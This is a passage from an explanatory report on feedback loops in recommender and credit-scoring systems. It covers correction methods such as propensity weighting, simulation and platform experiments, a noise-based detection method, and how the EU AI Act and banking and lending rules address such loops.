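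Real systems don't choose viewers at random, so they need a separate display rate for each kind of user. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 users are horror fans, and 240 of them would click on a certain horror film, compared with 60 of the other 600 users. The system shows the film to half the fans and 5% of the others, and records 120 clicks from fans and 3 from others. Dividing all 123 clicks by the overall display rate of 23% gives 535, far above the true total of 300. Using the separate rates gives 120 ÷ 0.5 + 3 ÷ 0.05, which is 300. This assumes that within each group the labels are missing at random.

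The method becomes unreliable when a display rate is close to zero. If the platform shows a film to only 2 of its 1,000 users, each click counts as 500. If 300 of the 1,000 would click, the estimate will be 0 about 49% of the time, 500 about 42% of the time and 1,000 about 9% of the time. These average 300, but each is off by at least 200. A system that only ever shows its highest-ranked items has no clicks to weight for the rest of its catalogue.

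There are several ways to limit the damage:

- **Capping the weights.** The platform can treat every display rate below 5%, say, as 5%, so that no click counts more than 20 times. The estimate for the rarely shown film is then 0, 20 or 40, which is much steadier but far too low. Schnabel and colleagues show that overstating small rates can still pay off if it reduces the random error more than it increases the bias.
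- **Self-normalizing.** The platform divides by the total of the weights instead of the number of users. Suppose it gives each user a 10% chance of seeing a film, but by luck 120 people see it and 36 click. The ordinary estimate is 360. Dividing the weighted clicks (360) by the weighted displays (1,200) gives 30%, or 300 people. This adds a small bias but usually reduces the random error.
- **Combining weights with predictions.** A doubly robust estimator, like the one in the credit study, uses the weighted records only to correct a model's predictions.
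- **Displaying more items at random.** This raises the rates themselves, and it is the only one of the four that provides data on items the system would never show.

Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that choosing all recommendations at random would cut viewing on Netflix by 16%. If the loss is proportional, choosing 1% of them at random would cut viewing by about 0.16%. Some platforms have made random recommendations on a small scale. The Chinese video app Kuaishou inserted randomly chosen videos into users' feeds for two weeks, and Gao and Lei (2022), in *KuaiRand*, released millions of the responses, including clicks, likes and viewing time. Other researchers can use these responses as a random sample for checking recommender models.

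### How far the correction helps

Schnabel and colleagues first tested the method on data where they knew every rating. They took a public set of film ratings from 944 users, filled in the missing ratings with a model, and revealed 5% of all the ratings. To imitate real users, who mostly rate films they like, they made a one-star rating 1/64 as likely to appear as a four- or five-star one.

They then compared two flawed sets of predictions. The first predicted five stars for some films whose true rating was one, and the second predicted five stars for the same number of films whose true rating was four. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. On the revealed ratings alone, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked much better, because nearly all the one-star ratings that would have shown their mistakes were missing. Weighting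 recovered both true values.

The researchers also used two real data sets in which people had rated some randomly chosen items. In the first, 15,400 users of Yahoo's music service rated songs they chose themselves, and 5,400 of them also rated ten random songs each. Training with weights cut the mean squared error on the random songs from 1.891 to 0.989. In the second, 290 people shopped for a coat in a simulated online store, and training with weights cut the error from 1.202 to 1.093.

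The larger gain depended on a small random sample. In the Yahoo data, users' chance of rating a song depended on how much they liked it, so the labels were missing not at random. The researchers set aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate this dependence. For the coats, they estimated the chance of a rating from recorded features such as age and coat type. Both data sets mainly reflect what people chose to rate, so they test the bias from a system's own displays less directly.

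### Simulated users who grow alike

Errors in one round of training matter more if they accumulate. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this with 100 users, each of whom chose one item per round from a ranked list. Ten new items became available each round. They compared six recommenders, including one that ranked items at random and an "ideal" one that knew each user's true tastes. They trained each recommender either a single time halfway through the simulation or in every round after the tenth, and averaged the results over ten runs.

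To measure how alike users had become, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated the Jaccard index, the number of items both had chosen divided by the number at least one of them had chosen. If two people choose ten items each, with five in common, the index is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. The ideal recommender also makes people with similar tastes choose similar items, so they counted only the similarity beyond what it would produce.

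When recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly too alike and then drifted back to the ideal level of similarity. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than their tastes justified. This effect grew with each round, without a matching gain in how much users liked what they chose. Recommending the most popular items had the strongest effect when the researchers paired users at random. In general, the users whose choices suited them least were also the most similar to their nearest neighbours, which suggests that people with unusual tastes are harmed more.

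The simulated users knew, on average, 98% of each item's value to them before choosing it. A recommender could therefore help them only by sorting the list, so the simulation may understate the benefits of real systems that introduce people to things they have never heard of.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, built a more realistic simulation from real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm music listening. They retrained eight recommenders monthly for two simulated years and varied how often users followed the recommendations instead of choosing for themselves. With the Amazon data, the similarity between users under three of the recommenders was more than twice as high when users always followed recommendations as when they never did. With the Last.fm data, which has far more items per user, the largest increase was about 15%, and one recommender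 made users slightly less alike.

The variety in each person's own choices also fell over time on both platforms. It fell at every rate of following recommendations, including zero, so the decline is weaker evidence against recommenders than it appears. The simulated users drew 40% of their own options from things they had often chosen before, so habit may explain much of the decline.

### Few remedies get a live test

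Chaney and colleagues point out that tests on logged data favour systems similar to the one that generated the data, because users could respond only to what that system showed them. A remedy that shows different items may therefore score badly on logged data even if users would prefer it.

*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) reviews remedies that researchers had tested under realistic conditions, with live users or in a simulation that retrains the model. Of the 347 papers screened, 24 qualified, including two that were not about recommenders. Ten of the 24 used live experiments, three of them alongside simulations, and the other 14 used only simulations. The review excluded tests on fixed data, which are much more common. An earlier survey of remedies for popularity bias found that 115 of 127 studies had used only such tests.

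The live experiments mostly measured commercial success. By the review's coding, only three of the ten reported a fairness measure, compared with eight of the 14 simulations. A remedy that raises clicks may still leave less popular artists or sellers without an audience.

### Detecting a loop with random noise

A platform has to detect a feedback loop before correcting it, which can be hard in a large system where many models use one another's outputs. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a search engine that predicts whether a web page is news, partly from how often people click on it. If the engine prominently displays pages it classifies as news, they get more clicks and look even more like news the next day.

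Comparing today's predictions with tomorrow's doesn't reveal the loop, because the two would be similar anyway. The researchers, several of whom worked at Google, propose adding random noise:

1. Calculate today's prediction for each page as usual.
2. Add a small random number to each prediction, and let the live system use the altered version.
3. Calculate tomorrow's predictions in the normal way.
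4. Estimate what tomorrow's prediction would be on average for each level of today's original prediction, and subtract it.
5. Check whether the remainder is related to the noise.

The noise is unrelated to anything about the pages, so it can affect tomorrow's predictions only through the system's influence on the world. Suppose many pages have a prediction of 50%, and the platform randomly raises half of them to 51% and lowers the other half to 49%. The next day, predictions average 50.6% for the first half and 50.2% for the second. Both averages are above 50%, perhaps because of a busy news day, but the first is 0.4 points higher than the second. Since the noise separated the two halves by 2 points, each point added to today's prediction adds 0.2 points to tomorrow's.

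Smaller noise disturbs users less but requires more data. The standard error of the estimated feedback is the natural spread of tomorrow's predictions divided by the product of the noise's spread and the square root of the number of pages. If the natural spread is 10 points and the noise has a spread of 1 point, a standard error of 0.05 requires 40,000 pages. Step 4 removes the part of the natural spread that today's prediction explains. If 3 points remain, 3,600 pages are enough.

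The method can also fit a curve, which matters if feedback begins only when a prediction crosses a threshold. Wager and colleagues tried this in a pilot using about 100,000 records from a search engine's then-current classifier. They altered the historical records according to about six rules that imitated feedback and simulated five periods, without adding noise to the live service. The method recovered roughly the right shape, including a jump at the threshold.

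The pilot therefore shows that the method can detect feedback of a plausible size, but it does not show that the search engine had any. The method also treats each item separately, although raising one result on a page pushes another down. To work on a recommender, the method would have to account for that competition.

### Experiments on large platforms

A field experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users shows how a small change in what a system displays can alter its later recommendations. In spring 2022 the platform ran a campaign of videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, it slightly raised these videos' ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one.

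Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, and 2% of the second did. The campaign backfired, raising late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% that week. Eight weeks after the boost ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues argue that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it had no data that would correct its estimate of their interest. The reminders supplied that data, much as exploration bonuses can in hiring. The results only partly support this explanation. Recommendations did shift towards categories that celebrity fans tend to watch, and users watched a larger share of what the system recommended. But if the reminders had revealed a hidden taste for celebrities, celebrity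 videos should have gained the most. Over the next eight weeks, their share of recommendations rose by only 0.6%, while that of gaming videos rose by 3.9%. The experiment is strong evidence that the campaign had lasting effects, but weaker evidence for this explanation of them.

Better recommenders can also make viewing less concentrated. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, report an experiment on 8.6 million Netflix subscribers from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got every improvement Netflix introduced over 60 days. The researchers measured concentration as the sum of each title's squared share, so two equally popular titles score 0.5 and ten score 0.1. The improvements reduced the concentration of recommendations by 5.7% and of plays by 1.2%, and viewing time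 rose by 0.37%.

Moderately popular titles gained at the expense of the top 5%, while the less popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, explain that a recommender suggests hits when it has too little data to match a user with something more specific. Better algorithms can do more with limited data, but there is still too little data on the least popular titles.

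Concentration is more harmful when the items are scarce. Timee is a Japanese platform for short work shifts, where workers mark job listings as favourites and receive a notification when the employer posts a shift. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) reports that recommending the listings workers were most likely to mark concentrated attention on popular ones with few openings. In an experiment randomized by prefecture, showing listings with unfilled shifts more often increased the number of workers matched with jobs.

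### Do loops just reflect what users want?

A platform can argue that a loop promoting popular items is working as it should, because those items are popular on account of people liking them. Stoecker and colleagues accept that this can be true, but say it is hard to tell whether an item's popularity comes from its quality or from the system.

Zielnicki and colleagues tried to separate users' existing tastes from the effect of recommendations, using a model of the choices of two million American Netflix users. They compared how likely users are to watch a title the system recommends to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. Existing taste accounted for 51.3% of the difference, because the system recommends titles to people who were already likely to watch them. Another 41.9% came from targeting, meaning that a recommendation has a larger effect on the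 people the system selects than on others. The remaining 6.8% was the effect of recommending a title to an average user. The model's predictions agreed well with a separate randomized experiment, though most of the researchers worked for Netflix.

The platform's reply is therefore partly right. Users' tastes explain much of what they watch, and replacing personal recommendations with a list of the most popular titles would cut viewing by an estimated 12%. But even for an average user, a recommendation roughly triples the chance of watching a title, so a system that treats every view as evidence of taste will greatly underestimate the effect of its own recommendations.

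The 2025 Netflix experiment is harder to reconcile with the objection that the earlier concentration on hits simply reflected demand, because showing fewer hits slightly increased viewing. This implies that some of the hits' earlier lead came from a lack of data about other titles.

Viewing time is also an imperfect measure of what people want. The users who stayed up later after a video told them to go to sleep may have been glad to find more to watch or may have regretted it the next morning, but the platform's system learned from the extra viewing in either case.

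## The European Union's rule on feedback loops

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems, meaning those whose use could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 15(4), which the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives in full, high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they reach the market must be designed to remove the risk of feedback loops or lower it "as far as possible". The article describes a loop as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Developers must also take suitable steps against any loop that remains.

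Article 10 requires a high-risk system's training, validation and test data to be examined for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Article 10 regulates a system's inputs, as *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains, while Article 15(4) regulates its outputs, but only if the system goes on learning.

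### What a provider must do

Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or uses it under its own name. A bank that builds its own scorecard is a provider. An employer that buys screening software is a deployer, with lighter duties. A bank with its own scorecard must:

1. Examine its data for harmful biases, including those that its earlier decisions caused.
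2. Take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases.
3. If the scorecard goes on learning, design it so that its decisions distort later data as little as possible.
4. Declare its accuracy, and how the bank measured it, in the instructions for use.
5. Describe planned changes in the technical documentation.
6. Monitor the scorecard in use.

Monitoring is harder for a vendor, which learns what happened to the people its system screened only if its customers report back. For police systems, a recital (a non-binding explanatory paragraph) reproduced by the Future of Life Institute excludes sensitive operational data from monitoring. A vendor may therefore never see the records that would reveal a feedback loop.

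### Which uses count, and from when

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. A system can also be high-risk because of the product laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties.

| Use | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring individuals' creditworthiness | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
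| Screening job applicants | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Predicting reoffending for courts or police | Generally yes, unless the Act bans it | 2 December 2027 |
| Emergency patient triage | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical software that an outside body must certify | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Forecasting where crime will happen | Generally no | – |
| Choosing tax returns to audit | Generally no | – |
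| Recommending films or music | Generally no | – |

A job platform's recommender may count as high-risk, because Annex III includes targeted job advertisements.

Systems already in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. Under another recital, a significant change is equivalent to a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that affects compliance and that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). A scorecard from 2026 never had such an assessment. Its owner could argue that routine retraining does not change the design, and a regulator could reply that nobody had assessed the retraining. If the owner is right, an existing feedback loop could continue indefinitely.

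Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the delay did not fix them.

### Does periodic retraining count as learning?

It is unclear whether Article 15(4) covers missing labels. The Act defines "input data" as the data from which a system produces an output, and defines training data separately. Read literally, the clause would cover a loan that changes a borrower's credit score, but not a refusal that leaves a gap in the training data. However, the clause applies only to systems that continue to learn, which suggests a broader reading, since a changed credit score also affects a model that has stopped learning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also takes the broader view and includes selection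 bias among the problems the clause addresses.

They interpret "continue to learn" more narrowly, as online learning, in which a model updates continually as data arrive. On that reading, the clause might not cover a lender that retrains its scorecard every quarter. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, instead treat periodic retraining as a change that a provider can plan in advance for a system that continues to learn. A recital describes these systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a scorecard that retrains itself on a schedule better than one that staff refit, test and release by hand. Yet both scorecards can learn from the same selected records, so the broader reading suits the purpose of the clause better.

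Even under the narrow reading, Article 10 applies to the data for each high-risk model, so a lender that retrains by hand must still look for biases that its earlier decisions caused. It is exempt only from the stricter duty to reduce the risk "as far as possible".

Planned retraining does not require a new conformity assessment. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that retraining is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists the boundary between planned changes and substantial modifications among the questions a provider must answer. A provider's plan could also include a feedback loop. The lender in the two-type example could plan to retrain every round on its latest borrowers, and each version would follow the plan while its estimate for type B stayed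 at 45%.

### Models that nobody retrains

Article 15(4) does not apply to a model that never learns after release, although changes in the population can make such a model less accurate. Nolte and colleagues argue that its provider may still have to address feedback loops under Article 15(1), which requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle.

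Testing on selected records falls mainly under Article 10, which requires test data to be "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's purpose. A scorecard's purpose is to assess applicants, so a test set of only approved borrowers seems not to meet this requirement. The lender in the two-type example would declare an error rate of 20%, when the true rate among applicants is 40%.

But the Act does not prescribe how to measure accuracy, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* notes, and the word "sufficiently" is open to interpretation. A lender could truthfully declare that its accuracy figure covers only borrowers, but no one would learn from this how many good applicants the model rejects. The paper also proposes that providers declare an upper limit on the chance that a retrained version falls below a stated standard. That would help only if the test included rejected applicants or corrected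 for their absence.

### A random check sample is not compulsory

Neither article mentions random samples. The argument that the Act sometimes requires them depends on the phrase "as far as possible". Reweighting cannot recover outcomes below a fixed cutoff, so a lender that could accept a few applicants below the cutoff and chooses not to has arguably not reduced the risk as far as possible. In credit simulations, approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to reveal the feedback loop.

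The counterargument is that the rest of the Act requires providers to consider the system's purpose and the current state of technology, and allows them to leave some risk if it is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues conclude that choosing the right level of robustness involves balancing it against other requirements. A lender could argue that lending to likely defaulters harms them, and that cautious estimates for rejected applicants are an adequate substitute. That defence is reasonable if the lender has checked those estimates against outside evidence, such as credit bureau data on loans that rejected applicants got elsewhere, but without such a check it relies on the assumption in doubt.

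The US tax authority's National Research Program shows that a public body can maintain a random sample for years, but the Act would not require a European tax office to do the same.

### Standards and guidance

Much of the detail will come from harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the others.

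*High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the duties will follow. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Commission is also preparing guidelines on substantial modification. It must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

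There is little private guidance on the rule so far. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the practitioner newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, calls the rule on feedback loops Article 15's "most under-documented obligation". Its example is a screening tool that receives outcome data only for the candidates it advanced.

### How bank supervisors approach the same problem

American and British bank supervisors have no equivalent clause on feedback loops, but their expectations cover a bank's models whether or not the models keep learning after deployment. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, in which they told banks to have independent staff challenge their models, compare forecasts with outcomes and analyse cases in which employees overrode a model. Such overrides can point to unrecorded factors.

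In the guidance, the agencies also asked banks to track data that did not represent their portfolio. A portfolio consists of loans already made, so data on approved borrowers could represent it and still produce a scorecard that is wrong about applicants. The agencies have since announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, according to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026).

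In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. They too call for independent validation and regular monitoring. Supervisors in both countries can question a bank about rejected applicants, but neither set of expectations specifically includes collecting those applicants' outcomes.

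### May a lender approve applicants by lottery?

US discrimination law does not seem to prevent lenders from approving some rejected applicants at random. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from treating applicants differently because of race, sex, age and certain other characteristics, and a lottery that gives every rejected applicant the same chance uses none of these. Regulation B, which implements the law, defines a statistically sound scoring system as one based on creditworthy and uncreditworthy *applicants*, and requires lenders to revalidate it periodically. Its official commentary suggests checking the delinquency rate in each score band. That method covers only people who received loans, so a few random approvals would make it more informative.

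A lottery could become illegal if the lender varied the odds by a protected characteristic, such as by giving women a better chance because it had less data on them. The exploring model in the hiring study used race and sex in its bonus, so a lender could not safely copy that version. Meding notes that direct discrimination requires no intent under EU law. A neutral rule that disadvantages a group is lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate means.

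American lenders must also give refused applicants specific reasons. If the lottery only adds approvals below the cutoff, lenders can give the people who lose it the usual reasons for their low scores. If it also turned away people above the cutoff, the true reason for those refusals would be chance.

Laws on responsible lending are a bigger obstacle. Under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which applies through national rules from 20 November 2026, a lender may grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. British rules require lenders to properly consider whether a borrower can afford the loan. At Monedo, 66% of the people who got loans without scoring fell badly behind on repayments, so repeating that experiment in the EU today would be hard to justify.

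The directive could even keep a model's mistake from being corrected. In the two-type example, the lender estimates type B's repayment rate at 45%. If "likely" means more likely than not, the directive would bar the lender from making the loans that would reveal the true rate of 70%, unless it has other evidence about individual applicants, such as their income and spending.

A lender has more room to experiment with applicants just below its commercial cutoff. If it needs 90% of borrowers to repay, it may refuse someone with a 75% chance of repaying, even though that person is likely to repay. It could approve some of these applicants by lottery and learn whether its estimates for them are right. It would learn nothing directly about people its model rates far lower.

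### Enforceable, or too vague to check?

The argument that the duty can be enforced is that much of it leaves written evidence. An authority can ask for the bias examination, the planned changes and the test results, and can check whether the test data include anyone the system rejected. For banks, that authority will usually be the national financial supervisor. Fines for breaching the high-risk requirements can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

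*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* shows what such evidence could look like in a credit system. Every proposed change must pass automatic tests before going live, and a log records each acceptance and rejection. The tests for accuracy and feedback loops check that a new version is no worse than its predecessor, use held-out data and track missed warnings. No bad change got through, although the paper calls this a weak test. Held-out data would not reveal a feedback loop if they came only from past approvals.

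The first objection to the rule is that the Act does not define "bias", "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance, as Meding and Nolte and colleagues point out, and "as far as possible" sets no numerical limit. For most Annex III uses, including credit and hiring, providers also carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A checklist such as Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes a question about whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy and error rates, and a lender could answer yes with figures for approved borrowers alone.

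A more basic problem is that the feedback loop can hide the bias in the "possibly biased" outputs the duty covers. A lender that checks equality of opportunity only among the people it accepted will never find a gap between groups. It could conclude in good faith that it has no bias to mitigate, and an inspector with the same records could not prove it wrong.

An authority can therefore enforce the duty to examine and document a loop more easily than the duty to reduce it. A standard could make the duty to reduce a loop easier to enforce by requiring providers to report, for each kind of case, how many the system assessed and how many have a recorded outcome. The two-type lender would have to report that it assessed 400 type B applicants in every round and has no recorded outcomes for them. Meding cautions that standards must stay within the law, but this one would only specify how to do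 the examination that Article 10 already requires.
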